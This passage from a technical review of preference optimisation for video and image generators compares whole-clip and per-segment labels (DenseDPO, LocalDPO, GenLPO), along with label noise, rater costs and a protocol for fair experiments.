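Flaws can appear and disappear during a video, so one clip of a pair may look better at the start and the other at the end. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of five-second clips one second at a time. In more than 60% of the pairs, raters preferred each clip for at least one of the five seconds. A single label for such a pair is wrong about part of it, whichever clip the rater picks.

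### A preference for stillness

Whole-clip labels also favour videos with little motion. Developers usually generate the two clips of a pair from independent noise, so the clips differ in motion and layout as well as in quality. Current generators produce clean slow clips more reliably than clean fast ones. A rater may therefore have to choose between a dancer who barely moves and one who dances properly but has a distorted arm, and most raters pick the first. Each choice is reasonable, but over thousands of pairs the preferred clips tend to have less motion, and DPO trains the model to generate less of it. Wu and colleagues call this motion bias and compare it to raters' preference for longer answers in text.

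On 419 prompts describing human action, ordinary DPO with whole-clip labels lowered a model's dynamic degree, a VBench measure of how much motion its videos contain, from 83.7 to 72.6.

Automatic graders can inherit the bias. The reward model in *VisionReward* (2024) answers yes-or-no questions about a video, then combines the answers using weights fitted to human choices. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated clips and made a frozen copy of each by repeating one frame. VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher about 70% of the time. VideoAlign's reward model, which averages its ratings instead of fitting weights to overall choices, scored the frozen copy higher less than 21% of the time. *McSc* (2025) likewise reports a strong negative correlation between a reward model's motion scores and its other quality scores. The reward in the ViPO experiments had a similar effect, since DanceGRPO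 reduced motion without any new human labels.

Raters sometimes can't choose a winner. In *RealDPO*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) show three clips generated from one prompt, all with badly drawn limb movements, and note that raters struggle to pick the best. Wu and colleagues collected whole-clip labels for 30,000 pairs and had only about 10,000 left after removing ties.

### Pairs that share their motion

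DenseDPO makes both clips of a pair from the same real video $x$. It mixes the video with two different samples of noise,

$$x_A = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\varepsilon_A, \qquad x_B = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\varepsilon_B$$

and the model denoises each mixture into a finished clip. The noise level $\eta$ is the same for both clips and lies between 0.65 and 0.8. The early denoising steps settle the overall motion, and the mixtures skip those steps, so both clips follow the movements of the real video. They differ in details such as hands and faces. A rater can no longer pick the stiller clip, because neither is much stiller than the other.

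The shared motion also makes it possible to compare segments. The third second of clip A shows the same moment as the third second of clip B, which is rarely true of clips generated independently. For each second $f$, a rater gives a label $l_f$ of $+1$ if A is better, $-1$ if B is better and 0 for a tie. Let $I_t^f(x)$ be the model's improvement over its reference in denoising that second. The loss is

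$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{f} l_f\,\big[I_t^f(x_A) - I_t^f(x_B)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

When every label is $+1$, this is the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss. If A wins the first three seconds and B wins the last two, training favours A's opening and B's ending. Seconds labelled as ties do not contribute to the loss.

The code in the paper's appendix applies $\log\sigma$ to each frame separately and averages the results, whereas this formula sums inside the sigmoid. Suppose the model ranks one segment correctly by a margin of 3 and another wrongly by a margin of 1. In the formula, the margins add up to 2, and both segments get the same small coefficient of about 0.12. In the code, the first gets 0.05 and the second 0.73, so training concentrates on the segment the model ranks wrongly. Developers who want to reproduce the results should probably follow the code.

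### Separating aligned pairs from segment labels

Wu and colleagues trained their own text-to-video model in several ways. One, which they call StructuralDPO, uses aligned pairs with one label per clip. The table shows separate VisionReward ratings on 128 prompts with difficult motion, so the weights behind the bias towards frozen clips don't affect them.

| Labels | Pairs labelled | Match to text | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Motion |
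|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| Whole clip, independent pairs | 30,000 | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| Whole clip, aligned pairs (StructuralDPO) | 30,000 | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Majority vote of segment labels, aligned pairs | 10,000 | 0.847 | 0.342 | 0.608 | 0.645 |
| Segment labels, aligned pairs (DenseDPO) | 10,000 | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

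DenseDPO roughly matched ordinary DPO on the first three ratings and kept all of the original model's motion. In a user study on the same prompts, people also found more motion in DenseDPO's clips than in ordinary DPO's, and otherwise rated the two methods about equally.

DenseDPO needed a third as many labelled pairs, but this didn't save labelling time. Annotating 10,000 pairs second by second took about as long as giving 30,000 pairs one label each. The second-by-second labels required 50,000 judgements rather than 30,000, so judging a one-second segment took roughly 60% as long as judging a whole clip. The two methods also produced similar numbers of usable training pairs. More than 80% of the densely labelled pairs had at least one second with a clear winner, which leaves over 8,000, compared with about 10,000 from whole-clip labels.

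The aligned pairs account for most of the recovered motion. Training on them without any segment labels raised the motion rating from 0.535 to 0.652, recovering about 80% of what ordinary DPO had lost, but the other three ratings fell.

The majority-vote row shows what separate segment labels add. Wu and colleagues merged the same segment judgements into one label per clip and trained on those. The result was almost identical to StructuralDPO, so DenseDPO's advantage doesn't come simply from raters judging short segments more carefully. Keeping the labels separate raised visual quality from 0.342 to 0.376 and motion from 0.645 to 0.680. This is a cleaner test of granularity than most of the image experiments, because the pairs and the judgements stay the same. The effect is modest. The separate labels account for 18% of DenseDPO's total gain over the original model in visual quality, 17%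 in match to the text and 9% in temporal consistency. Wu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

### Why similar pairs can do harm

Aligned pairs with whole-clip labels gave worse quality than independent pairs, even though corrected pairs worked well for text and images. Wu and colleagues trace the problem to the parts that both clips share. These parts look like the real video, and DPO's opposite pushes on winner and loser would cancel there if the model's errors on the two clips were equal. However, a flaw in one part of the loser also disturbs the model's predictions for its unflawed parts, so the push away from the loser is stronger and the model gets worse at producing realistic content.

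They checked this with FLUX.1-dev and 5,195 real images. Blurring a central patch covering 6.25% of the image raised the model's error outside the patch as well, and stronger blur raised it further.

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, reach a similar conclusion from the gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the directions that make the winner and the loser more likely. A DPO update moves the model along $g_w - g_l$, so the winner's log-probability changes in proportion to

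$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

For nearly identical clips, the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ point in almost the same direction. If $g_w$ has length 1 and $g_l$ has length 1.5, the change is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the winner becomes less likely. The loser's gradient tends to be longer because the model fits flawed clips less well. Liu and colleagues add a penalty that applies whenever the model denoises the winner less well than its reference does. Without this penalty, the winner's error rose late in training.

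Segment labels solve only part of the problem. They exclude seconds in which the two clips tie, but a second with a distorted hand still contains a large area that both clips share. Wu and colleagues point out that labelling each pixel would solve more of it, but nobody could collect those labels by hand.

### Flipping and removing labels

Wu and colleagues also tested how many wrong labels DenseDPO can tolerate by reversing a random share of the winning and losing labels. In separate runs, they varied the number of labels.

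| Segment labels | Match to text | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 0.882 | 0.395 | 0.654 | 0.682 |
| Standard | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| 20% flipped | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.678 |
| Half as many | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| 40% flipped | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.668 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, DenseDPO did about as well as training on whole-clip labels for aligned pairs. It scored higher on visual quality and motion, the same on the other two ratings, and slightly lower on VBench's measure of image quality (58.1 against 59.8). With 40% flipped, it was clearly worse on everything except motion. Linear interpolation between the two runs gives a break-even point of 20% to 25% of labels flipped, depending on the rating.

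The measured tolerance is lower than the 35% that the earlier formula gives for five equal and independent parts. Two differences could explain this. The flips were added to mistakes the raters had already made. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% of all labels brings the error rate to 26%. The seconds of a clip also tend to be good or bad together. Independent seconds without ties would produce mixed labels in 94% of pairs, well above the observed figure, though ties account for some of the difference. A correlation of 0.3 between the seconds would lower the theoretical limit to about 27%. Both adjustments are guesses, but they suggest that a developer should aim for an error rate well under the formula's limit.

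Halving the labels did less damage than flipping 40% of them, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the quality of labels may matter more than their quantity. But halving did more damage than flipping 20%. By the standard correction for random errors, it should have done less, since halving leaves 50% of the information and 20% errors leave 36%. A likely reason is that the smaller dataset had only 5,000 pairs of clips, so the model was trained on less varied video. The flips were random, so this test doesn't measure how much harm a consistent bias would do.

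In another test with 5,000 pairs, two-second segments scored lower than one-second segments on every measure. Half-second segments scored slightly higher than one-second segments on visual quality (0.326 against 0.305) and slightly lower on motion, but required twice as much labelling. Wu and colleagues suspect that half a second is too short to judge movement.

### Automatic labels for short segments

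Short segments are also easier for a general vision-language model to judge. Wu and colleagues gave GPT o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, frames from both clips and asked which had fewer flaws. They had it judge each pair once in each order and counted contradictory answers as ties. The table shows how often each of several graders agreed with human labels when people had a clear preference.

| Grader | One-second segments | Whole clips |
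|---|---|---|
| GPT o3 | 70.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT o3, majority vote over segments | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| VideoAlign's reward model | 71.9% | 59.7% |
| VisionReward | 72.5% | 62.1% |

o3 was barely more accurate than chance when it labelled whole clips. When it labelled segments of each clip and the majority label was used for the whole, it was more accurate than the reward models trained for the task. Judging the parts first also gave a better label for the whole in *RLAIF-V*, where the parts were claims.

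Training on o3's segment labels gave a visual quality of 0.368 and a motion rating of 0.672, close to the 0.376 and 0.680 from human labels. The gap in temporal consistency was larger, at 0.598 against 0.632. The automatic labels covered 55,000 pairs, 5.5 times as many as the human labels. If the errors are random, 55,000 pairs with a 30% error rate carry about as much information as 8,800 correctly labelled pairs, so the similar results are plausible.

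Training on o3's whole-clip labels worked much worse, with a visual quality of 0.284. This comparison changes both the granularity and the accuracy of the labels. Training on the majority votes, one per clip, would have separated their effects, but Wu and colleagues report no such run for o3. They also observed that o3 doesn't correctly interpret complex movements such as cartwheels, partly because one second is too short to show them.

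A later comparison was less favourable to DenseDPO. Liu and colleagues used it to train another generator, with segment scores from a reward model instead of human labels. An automatic measure of realism rose from 0.804 to 0.819, against 0.810 for ordinary DPO. When people chose the best of four models' clips on six criteria, they picked DenseDPO's no more often than the original model's. The percentages fit a sample of only about 29 clips, and the poor result may come from the reward model more than from the method.

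Other methods divide the frame as well as the timeline. *Harness Local Rewards for Global Benefits* (2025) uses GPT-4o's judgements to train a reward model for patches of video, and combines it with a whole-video reward. In *LoGo* (2026), a local reward for geometric consistency made long videos more consistent but less sharp and vibrant. Giving the local and global rewards equal weight kept most of the gain in consistency without the loss of quality.

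### Damaging real videos

Developers can avoid judging segments or regions by creating the flaws themselves. LocalDPO, a method from *Mind the Generative Details* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a real video as the winner and damages part of it to make the loser. This process determines the label, and each pair requires only one generation.

The method draws a random closed shape with smooth edges, between a third of the frame and the full frame in height and width, and moves and rotates it from frame to frame. This gives a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside. The method then adds heavy noise to the video's latent and lets the frozen original model denoise it. After every step, it restores the original content outside the mask:

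$$z_{t-1} = M \odot \hat z_{t-1} + (1-M) \odot z_{t-1}^{\text{real}}$$

Here $\hat z_{t-1}$ is the model's output and $z_{t-1}^{\text{real}}$ is the real video noised to the level of that step. The finished losing video matches the real video outside the mask and is generated by the model inside it.

LocalDPO's training combines a DPO loss inside the mask, an ordinary DPO loss over the whole video, and a small term for imitating the real video. Huang and colleagues used 63,000 stock clips. LocalDPO raised VideoAlign's overall score for all three generators tested, on both sets of prompts. For the two CogVideoX models, people preferred its videos to those from ordinary DPO or plain fine-tuning in 89% of comparisons on average, across visual and overall quality. For the third, Wan2.1, they preferred LocalDPO overall in about 55% of comparisons and the alternative in about 15%.

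Motion improved less consistently. The smaller CogVideoX model's motion score fell from 0.774 to 0.717 on one set of prompts and from 0.385 to 0.313 on the other, and most human comparisons of motion were ties. The comparison with DenseDPO is also weak, because Huang and colleagues generated the clips for it from independent noise and labelled them with a reward model, instead of using DenseDPO's aligned pairs and human judgements.

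The ablation on the smaller CogVideoX model gives a better idea of what the local loss adds.

| Winner and loser | Loss | Image quality | VideoAlign overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.659 | 7.79 |
| Two generated clips | Whole video | 0.660 | 7.79 |
| Real clip and generated clip | Whole video | 0.658 | 7.78 |
| Real clip and damaged copy | Whole video, with imitation | 0.651 | 7.80 |
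| Real clip and damaged copy | The same, plus the loss inside the mask | 0.708 | 7.86 |

Training on the damaged copies barely improved the model until the loss focused on the damaged region. In the image experiments, by contrast, region weights helped little when the pairs already differed in one object. Shared content may explain part of the difference, since the winner and loser are identical outside the mask.

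The size of the updates could matter too. The masked loss is added to the existing losses, and it divides by the area of the mask, so a mask that covers a quarter of the video multiplies the errors inside it by four. The ablation doesn't include a run with a correspondingly stronger whole-video loss, which would show whether the location or the strength of the loss made the difference.

### Choosing regions from the model's own errors

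Random masks often cover regions that the model already generates well. *GenLPO* (Kuang, Tian et al., November 2026) instead chooses regions by looking for faults in the model's own videos. It applies this method to driving simulators, which generate street scenes from a specified camera path and a list of vehicle positions. These inputs make some errors easy to detect.

One test runs an object detector on the generated video and checks for vehicles that are missing or in the wrong place. It counts only vehicles that the detector finds in the real video, so that the detector's own failures don't become labels. The other test covers static surroundings such as roads and buildings. It estimates depth and motion in each frame, compares them with the camera's known movement, and selects the areas where the generated video fits that movement worse than the real video does.

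GenLPO copies the faulty content from the generated video into the real one, at the same place and time. It then repeats the test on the combined video and keeps the pair only if the fault is still there. After each of four rounds of training, it generates new videos and builds new pairs.

The table shows results for MagicDrive-V2, one of two simulators in the study. Fréchet video distance (FVD) measures how far the overall statistics of the generated videos are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

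| Training | Content of the damaged region | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 94.8 |
| DPO on real and generated videos | – | 91.1 |
| LocalDPO, random regions | Regenerated | 87.1 |
| Regions with missing or misplaced vehicles | Regenerated | 87.7 |
| The same, plus regions with inconsistent geometry | Regenerated | 83.9 |
| Both kinds of region | The model's own faults | 81.4 |
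| Both, with new pairs after each round | The model's own faults | 78.2 |

Targeting vehicles alone gave no better FVD than random regions, though it slightly improved a separate detector's ability to find vehicles in the generated video. Adding the geometric test helped. About a third of the total improvement over LocalDPO came from choosing better regions, a little under a third from using the model's own faults, and the rest from rebuilding the pairs during training. On the other simulator, UniMLVG, FVD fell from 36.1 to 34.1 with LocalDPO and to 29.3 with GenLPO. Each setting has a single result, and driving scenes vary much less than the videos people request from a general generator.

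### Whether synthetic damage resembles real faults

The supplement to *Mind the Generative Details* describes the flaws in LocalDPO's damaged regions as precisely reflecting the current limits of video generators. This is partly true, since both come from the same model. But the model fills in each region using the real content around it in the same frames, which supplies the lighting, the scene and much of the movement. Faults that build up over a whole clip, such as a face that slowly changes or a person who walks without getting anywhere, are therefore unlikely to appear. The supplement also acknowledges that the masks are placed at random, without regard to faces and hands, where viewers notice errors most.

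*TeleBoost* (2026) makes frozen clips by repeating frames from good videos, then uses them as the rejected examples for prompts that call for motion. These pairs directly counter motion bias, but a model can learn to avoid freezing completely and still produce slow, limited movement.

Kuang and colleagues measured the difference most directly. They kept the same criteria for choosing regions but replaced regenerated content with the model's real faults, which lowered FVD from 83.9 to 81.4. Part of the gain may have come from the repeated test that the new pairs also had to pass. Regenerated damage therefore seems to be a usable but imperfect substitute for real faults.

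Liu and colleagues found that realistic faults aren't enough if the two clips have little else in common. They compared several kinds of losing clip against real videos, using the same computing time for each. Complete generated clips, which contain the model's actual faults, gave a realism score of 0.830. Adding noise to the real video and letting the model restore it gave 0.862. Restricting training to the stretch of frames with the largest restoration errors raised this to 0.876. GenLPO can combine real faults with matching surroundings because the vehicle positions and camera path fix the layout of both videos, which an ordinary text prompt doesn't do.

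A label based on how the pair was constructed can also be wrong. The model may restore a patch of sky so well that nobody can tell it from the original, yet training still treats it as worse. The model can then learn to recognise differences that people don't see instead of improving its videos. Wu and colleagues encountered this when they gave the two clips of a pair different noise levels. The clip that stayed closer to the real video usually won, and the DPO loss fell quickly, but the generated videos got no better. GenLPO's repeated test guards against this by discarding pairs without a detectable fault, but no such test exists yet for most videos.

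## Budgeting labels and testing whether they paid

Constructed flaws need little rater time, but they cover only the faults a developer knows how to produce. For other faults, people or models have to judge individual parts of real outputs. Few studies report what this costs or how much raters agree.

### What raters' labels have cost

The most direct comparison comes from the question-answering study by Wu and colleagues, where each question took a worker about six minutes and cost $1.65 under either scheme. For localised labels, the worker marked the errors in one answer and rewrote it. For whole-output labels, the worker compared four answers in all six pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-grained feedback costs no more than preferences. This is true per question, but six minutes covered one answer with localised labels and four with whole-output labels. The time for localised labels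 also includes the rewriting, which only the reward model for missing information needed.

The table also includes figures on PRM800K from Lightman and colleagues, on RichHF-18K from Liang and colleagues, and on DenseDPO from a different Wu and colleagues.

| Dataset and unit | Amount | Raters | Time | Pay | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, reasoning steps | 1.09 million labels, about 800,000 kept | Number not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
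| Question answering, marked errors | One answer per question | 15 | 6 minutes per answer | $1.65 per answer | 83% on relevance, 92% on facts, 85% on completeness |
| Question answering, preferences | Six pairs per question | The same 15 | 6 minutes per six pairs | $1.65 per six pairs | Lower than for marked errors, no figure reported |
| RichHF-18K, points, prompt words and scores | 18,000 images | 27, with three per image | About 3,000 hours in total | Not reported | Scores identical for 25% of images and within one point for 85%; not reported for points |
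| DenseDPO, one-second segments | 10,000 pairs of clips | Number not reported | About the same total as for 30,000 whole-clip labels | Not reported | Not reported |
| DenseDPO, whole clips | 30,000 pairs of clips | Two per pair, plus a reviewer | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Labeling RichHF-18K took about 3.3 minutes per rater for each image, or 10 minutes per image across all raters. That time covers the points, the misrepresented words and four scores, so the time spent on the points alone is unknown.

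A budget also has to allow for discarded labels. Lightman and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the step labels they collected, including quality checks and steps that labellers couldn't judge. Before the main phase, each labeller graded 30 test solutions and had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. During the main phase, they kept adding test solutions and removed labellers whose accuracy slipped.

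Agreement rates are easier to use once converted into error rates. If two raters each mislabel a share $e$ of items, independently of each other, they agree on a share

$$1 - 2e(1-e)$$

Agreement of 83% then implies that each rater is wrong about 9% of the time, and 92% implies about 4%. Both error rates are well within the limits calculated earlier for five equal parts. But raters also agree when they make the same mistake. Liang and colleagues noticed that their raters marked faces and hands more than necessary, which high agreement would not have revealed. Mixing some real photographs into the task would show how often raters mark flaws that aren't there.

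Raw agreement percentages can also be misleadingly high when one label is common. In the question-answering study, 75% of answers were missing some information. Two workers who each applied that label at random to 75% of answers would agree 62.5% of the time, so the reported 85% agreement is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### What automatic labels cost in computing

For Monte Carlo step labels, the cost rises quickly with the number of steps. Suppose a solution has $n$ steps of equal length, and the developer samples $N$ continuations after each one. A continuation from step $i$ has to write the remaining $n-i$ steps, so labelling the solution takes as much generated text as

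$$\frac{N(n-1)}{2}$$

complete solutions. With eight continuations, this is 20 solutions' worth of text for a six-step solution and 76 for a 20-step one. A judge reads each solution once, although it may write a long explanation.

To label data automatically for DenseDPO, o3 compared 55,000 pairs of five-second clips one second at a time and in both orders, which took 550,000 queries of 16 frames each. Using both orders doubled the number of queries but raised accuracy on short segments by around 10%. Each DPO run took about 16 hours on 64 A100 GPUs, or about 1,000 GPU hours.

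Using a finished reward model can be much cheaper than labelling the data for it. In the question-answering study, running three reward models instead of one added only about 1% to the training time.

### A budget of 100 rater hours

Suppose a developer has 100 rater hours, or 6,000 minutes, to spend on pairs of outputs with five parts each. Comparing two whole outputs takes one minute, as in the question-answering study. Judging one part takes 0.6 times as long, roughly the ratio in DenseDPO, so judging all five takes three minutes. The developer can label either 6,000 pairs as whole outputs or 2,000 pairs part by part. Suppose also that raters are wrong in 20% of both kinds of judgment.

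The correction for random errors, $(1-2e)^2$, gives the worth of each label as a fraction of a perfect one. A part label is worth $0.6^2 = 0.36$. A whole-output label is worth less as evidence about a part, because even a perfect rater's choice matches the better version of a given part only 65% of the time. Its worth is

$$0.36 \times \Big(\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt 5}\Big)^2 \approx 0.0314$$

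For each part, the 2,000 part-by-part labels are equivalent to 720 perfect labels, and the 6,000 whole-output labels are equivalent to 188. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Whole-output labels | Part-by-part labels |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 188 | 720 |
| Part labels are wrong 35% of the time | 188 | 180 |
| Judging a pair part by part takes 12 minutes | 188 | 180 |
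| Differences between parts have a correlation of 0.3 | 460 | 720 |
| Differences between parts have a correlation of 0.6 | 823 | 720 |
| One part supplies 90% of the variance in overall quality (figures for that part) | 1,366 | 720 |

The answer is most likely to reverse if the assumption that all parts matter equally is wrong. If one part accounts for more than about 62% of the variance, whole-output labels provide more information about that part than part-by-part labels do, and most of the part-by-part budget goes to details that hardly affect the overall choice. A developer who knows which part matters most can do better than either method by asking only about that part. The same budget would then yield 10,000 judgements, which are as informative as 3,600 perfect labels.

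The 12-minute case is realistic for text, since workers in the question-answering study took six minutes to mark and correct each answer. Dropping the corrections would save some of that time.

Ties are a reason to prefer part-by-part labels. Raters called a tie on about two thirds of DenseDPO's whole-clip pairs, but on only about 12% of the answer pairs in the question-answering study. Losing two thirds of the labels to ties would reduce the value of the whole-output budget by less than two thirds, because the remaining pairs differ more clearly.

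Four times as much information also doesn't necessarily make the model four times better. Doubling DenseDPO's segment labels, for instance, improved its ratings only slightly. Before committing the full budget, a developer could have two raters label a few hundred pairs both ways, record the time, and recalculate the table with the measured values.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

A minimal pair is two outputs that differ in only one part. Any difference in quality must come from that part, so a label on the whole output is also a label on the part. In the budget above, 6,000 one-minute comparisons of minimal pairs, spread evenly over the five parts, would be worth 432 perfect labels per part. That is more than twice the value of ordinary whole-output labels, and the loss doesn't need to change. If the developer already knows which output is worse, raters only need to check a sample.

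In *Di3PO*, Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) built such pairs to train image generators to spell. They misspelled each word in a list by changing 20% of its characters. A language model described a background, and the image generator Imagen 3 drew a two-panel picture with the same background in both panels, the correct word in one and the misspelling in the other. They split the panels into two images and had another model check that the backgrounds matched and the words differed. They then trained SDXL with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on only 300 pairs.

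The evaluation used text-recognition software on images from 2,000 new prompts. In the last column, 1 means that the recognised text matches the request exactly.

| Training of SDXL | Word error rate | Similarity to the requested text |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.2% | 0.131 |
| Imitating the correctly spelled images | 72.1% | 0.129 |
| DPO on pairs with different backgrounds | 74.5% | 0.129 |
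| DPO on minimal pairs | 64.6% | 0.164 |

Imitating Imagen 3's images made no difference to spelling. That run is a useful control because Imagen 3 is a stronger generator than SDXL, so copying its images might have been enough to improve spelling. The comparison with pairs on different backgrounds supports using minimal pairs, although most words were still wrong after training. Reddy and colleagues sampled four images per prompt but report no repeated training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

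They argue that the opposite pushes on winner and loser cancel on the shared background, because Diffusion-DPO usually adds the same noise to both images. DenseDPO's analysis concludes instead that if a flaw in the loser disturbs its surroundings, the identical noise makes the push away from the loser dominate at every training step, not only on average.

The two accounts may apply to different kinds of flaw. In the blurring test by Wu and colleagues, the disturbance grew with the strength of the blur, and a crisp wrong letter may disturb its surroundings very little. A developer can check by tracking the denoising error on the shared background during training. If the error rises, the pairs are damaging content that was already good.

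Editing an existing image is another way to make pairs, but the edits are often neither small nor reliable. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one vision-language model criticised an image and another turned the criticism into editing instructions. A ControlNet-based editing method, which keeps the result close to the original, then carried them out. Only about 60% of the edited images scored higher than the originals on ImageReward. If ImageReward's scores are right, labelling every edit as the winner would be wrong about 40% of the time, and each label would be worth only about 4% of a perfect one.

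Zhao and colleagues therefore use a reward model to select the winner. Their instructions also tend to combine several changes. One example adds olive trees or scooters, alters the architecture and recolours the sea, so the resulting label isn't specific to any one change.

For video, Wu and colleagues suggest slightly changing the text prompt while keeping everything else fixed. The clip made from the original prompt would usually match that prompt better, so the pair can be labeled without a rater. They also suggest starting both clips from the same image, which preserves the layout but leaves more room for variation than DenseDPO's pairs.

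### A test protocol

"Equal data" and "equal rater time" are different conditions, and a fair test needs both. If whole-output labels are cheaper, the same hours will cover more pairs. The main runs would be:

| Run | Pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | Same pairs as C and D | One whole-output judgement per pair |
| B | As many pairs as the same rater time allows | One whole-output judgement per pair |
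| C | Same pairs as D | Part judgements merged into one label per pair |
| D | Fixed set | Part judgements kept separate |

Comparing D with B shows whether the local labels were worth the rater time. Comparing D with C measures the benefit of knowing where the better parts are, and comparing C with A shows whether judging the parts made raters more accurate about the whole. The merging rule matters because a majority vote gives a minor detail as much weight as the main subject. It would be fairer to weight the parts using weights fitted to a sample of overall choices. For automatic labels, computing time replaces rater time.

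Every run should start from the same checkpoint, use the same number of updates and get the same amount of hyperparameter tuning. Using the same hyperparameters for both rewards can be unfair because the best settings may differ. In the toxicity experiment, Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both rewards and chose settings that gave similar fluency. The best KL penalty was 0.3 for the whole-output reward and 0.1 for the sentence-level one.

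Testing a method that weights parts of the output requires two more runs. One gives every part the full method's average weight, and the other shuffles the weights within each output. ToPO's shuffled run achieved nearly half of the full method's PickScore gain over uniform weights. Without that run, the whole gain would have seemed to come from where the weights were placed.

A further run should flip a known share of the local labels. Random flips, as in DenseDPO, show how much noise the method tolerates. Labels could also be flipped in one direction, for instance by always preferring the smoother hand, to measure the effect of a consistent bias.

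The number of training runs depends on how much results vary between seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of $s$ across seeds, a difference of $d$ between two methods is two standard errors when each method has

$$m = \frac{8s^2}{d^2}$$

runs. With ToPO's standard deviation of 0.059 on PickScore, a difference of 0.1 takes three runs per method and a difference of 0.05 takes 12. Generating more images from one trained model doesn't replace these runs, because it measures a different source of variation.

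Blind human comparisons also need larger samples than most studies use. A 55–45 split is two standard errors from an even one only after 400 comparisons with a clear preference. In the question-answering study, 45% of comparisons ended in ties, so reaching 400 clear preferences would have taken about 730 comparisons, but the study used 200. Its evaluators had also supplied the training labels, so any bias they had could have affected both the labels and the evaluation, and new raters would make a better test.

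At least one automatic measure should have no connection to the training reward. Zhao and colleagues started with 100,000 human-labelled pairs and compared adding 100,000 edited pairs with adding 100,000 more human-labelled ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.440 on ImageReward with the edited pairs and 0.364 with the extra human-labelled pairs, but the two models were almost identical on PickScore, at 20.75 and 20.74. Relabelling the first 100,000 pairs with ImageReward, without editing any images, had also raised the ImageReward score from 0.278 to 0.391. Much of the apparent benefit of editing may therefore come from training on labels from the model that did the scoring. Human raters could have helped to settle this, but Zhao and colleagues didn't use any. Text recognition, used in the spelling experiment, is a better measure because no recognition score entered the training loss.

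### Signs of failure and what to do about them

When a model pads its outputs, they get longer while some of the rewards rise. In the question-answering study, lowering the weight of the relevance reward from 0.4 to 0.2 increased the average answer from 75 to 110 tokens. The fact model accepted 86% of sentences, up from 76%, but the relevance model accepted 43% of sub-sentences, down from 64%. Developers can detect this problem by plotting length and each reward separately, whereas the fact score alone would show only improvement. They can then restore the penalty for irrelevant text, or reward the change that each part makes instead of adding up scores for all the acceptable parts.

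Each patch of an image can also improve while the whole image still makes no sense. One warning sign is that raters who see isolated crops prefer the new model, but raters who see full images don't. To test whether a reward model catches this before training, a developer could replace a robot's right hand in an image with a well-drawn left one. If the score doesn't fall, the reward model can't detect this kind of error. Scoring both hands as one unit would help, as would keeping a whole-image reward alongside the local ones.

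When the reward keeps rising but human preference stays flat, the generator is probably exploiting the reward model. A small blind comparison every few checkpoints shows when this begins. The developer can then go back to the last checkpoint that people preferred, collect labels on its outputs, and update the reward model before continuing. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Wu and colleagues still saw unstable training and reward hacking when they updated all of their video model's parameters, so they had to use LoRA and stop early.

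A DPO loss that falls quickly while outputs fail to improve suggests that the model is separating winners from losers by an irrelevant feature. DenseDPO reports this problem when the two clips in a pair had different noise levels. The spelling pairs carry a similar risk because the correct word always came from the left panel, so any consistent difference between the panels would also separate winners from losers. To check for this, a developer can train a small classifier to pick the winner from the background alone. If it does better than chance, the developer should swap the panels in half of the pairs or discard the pairs it classifies easily.
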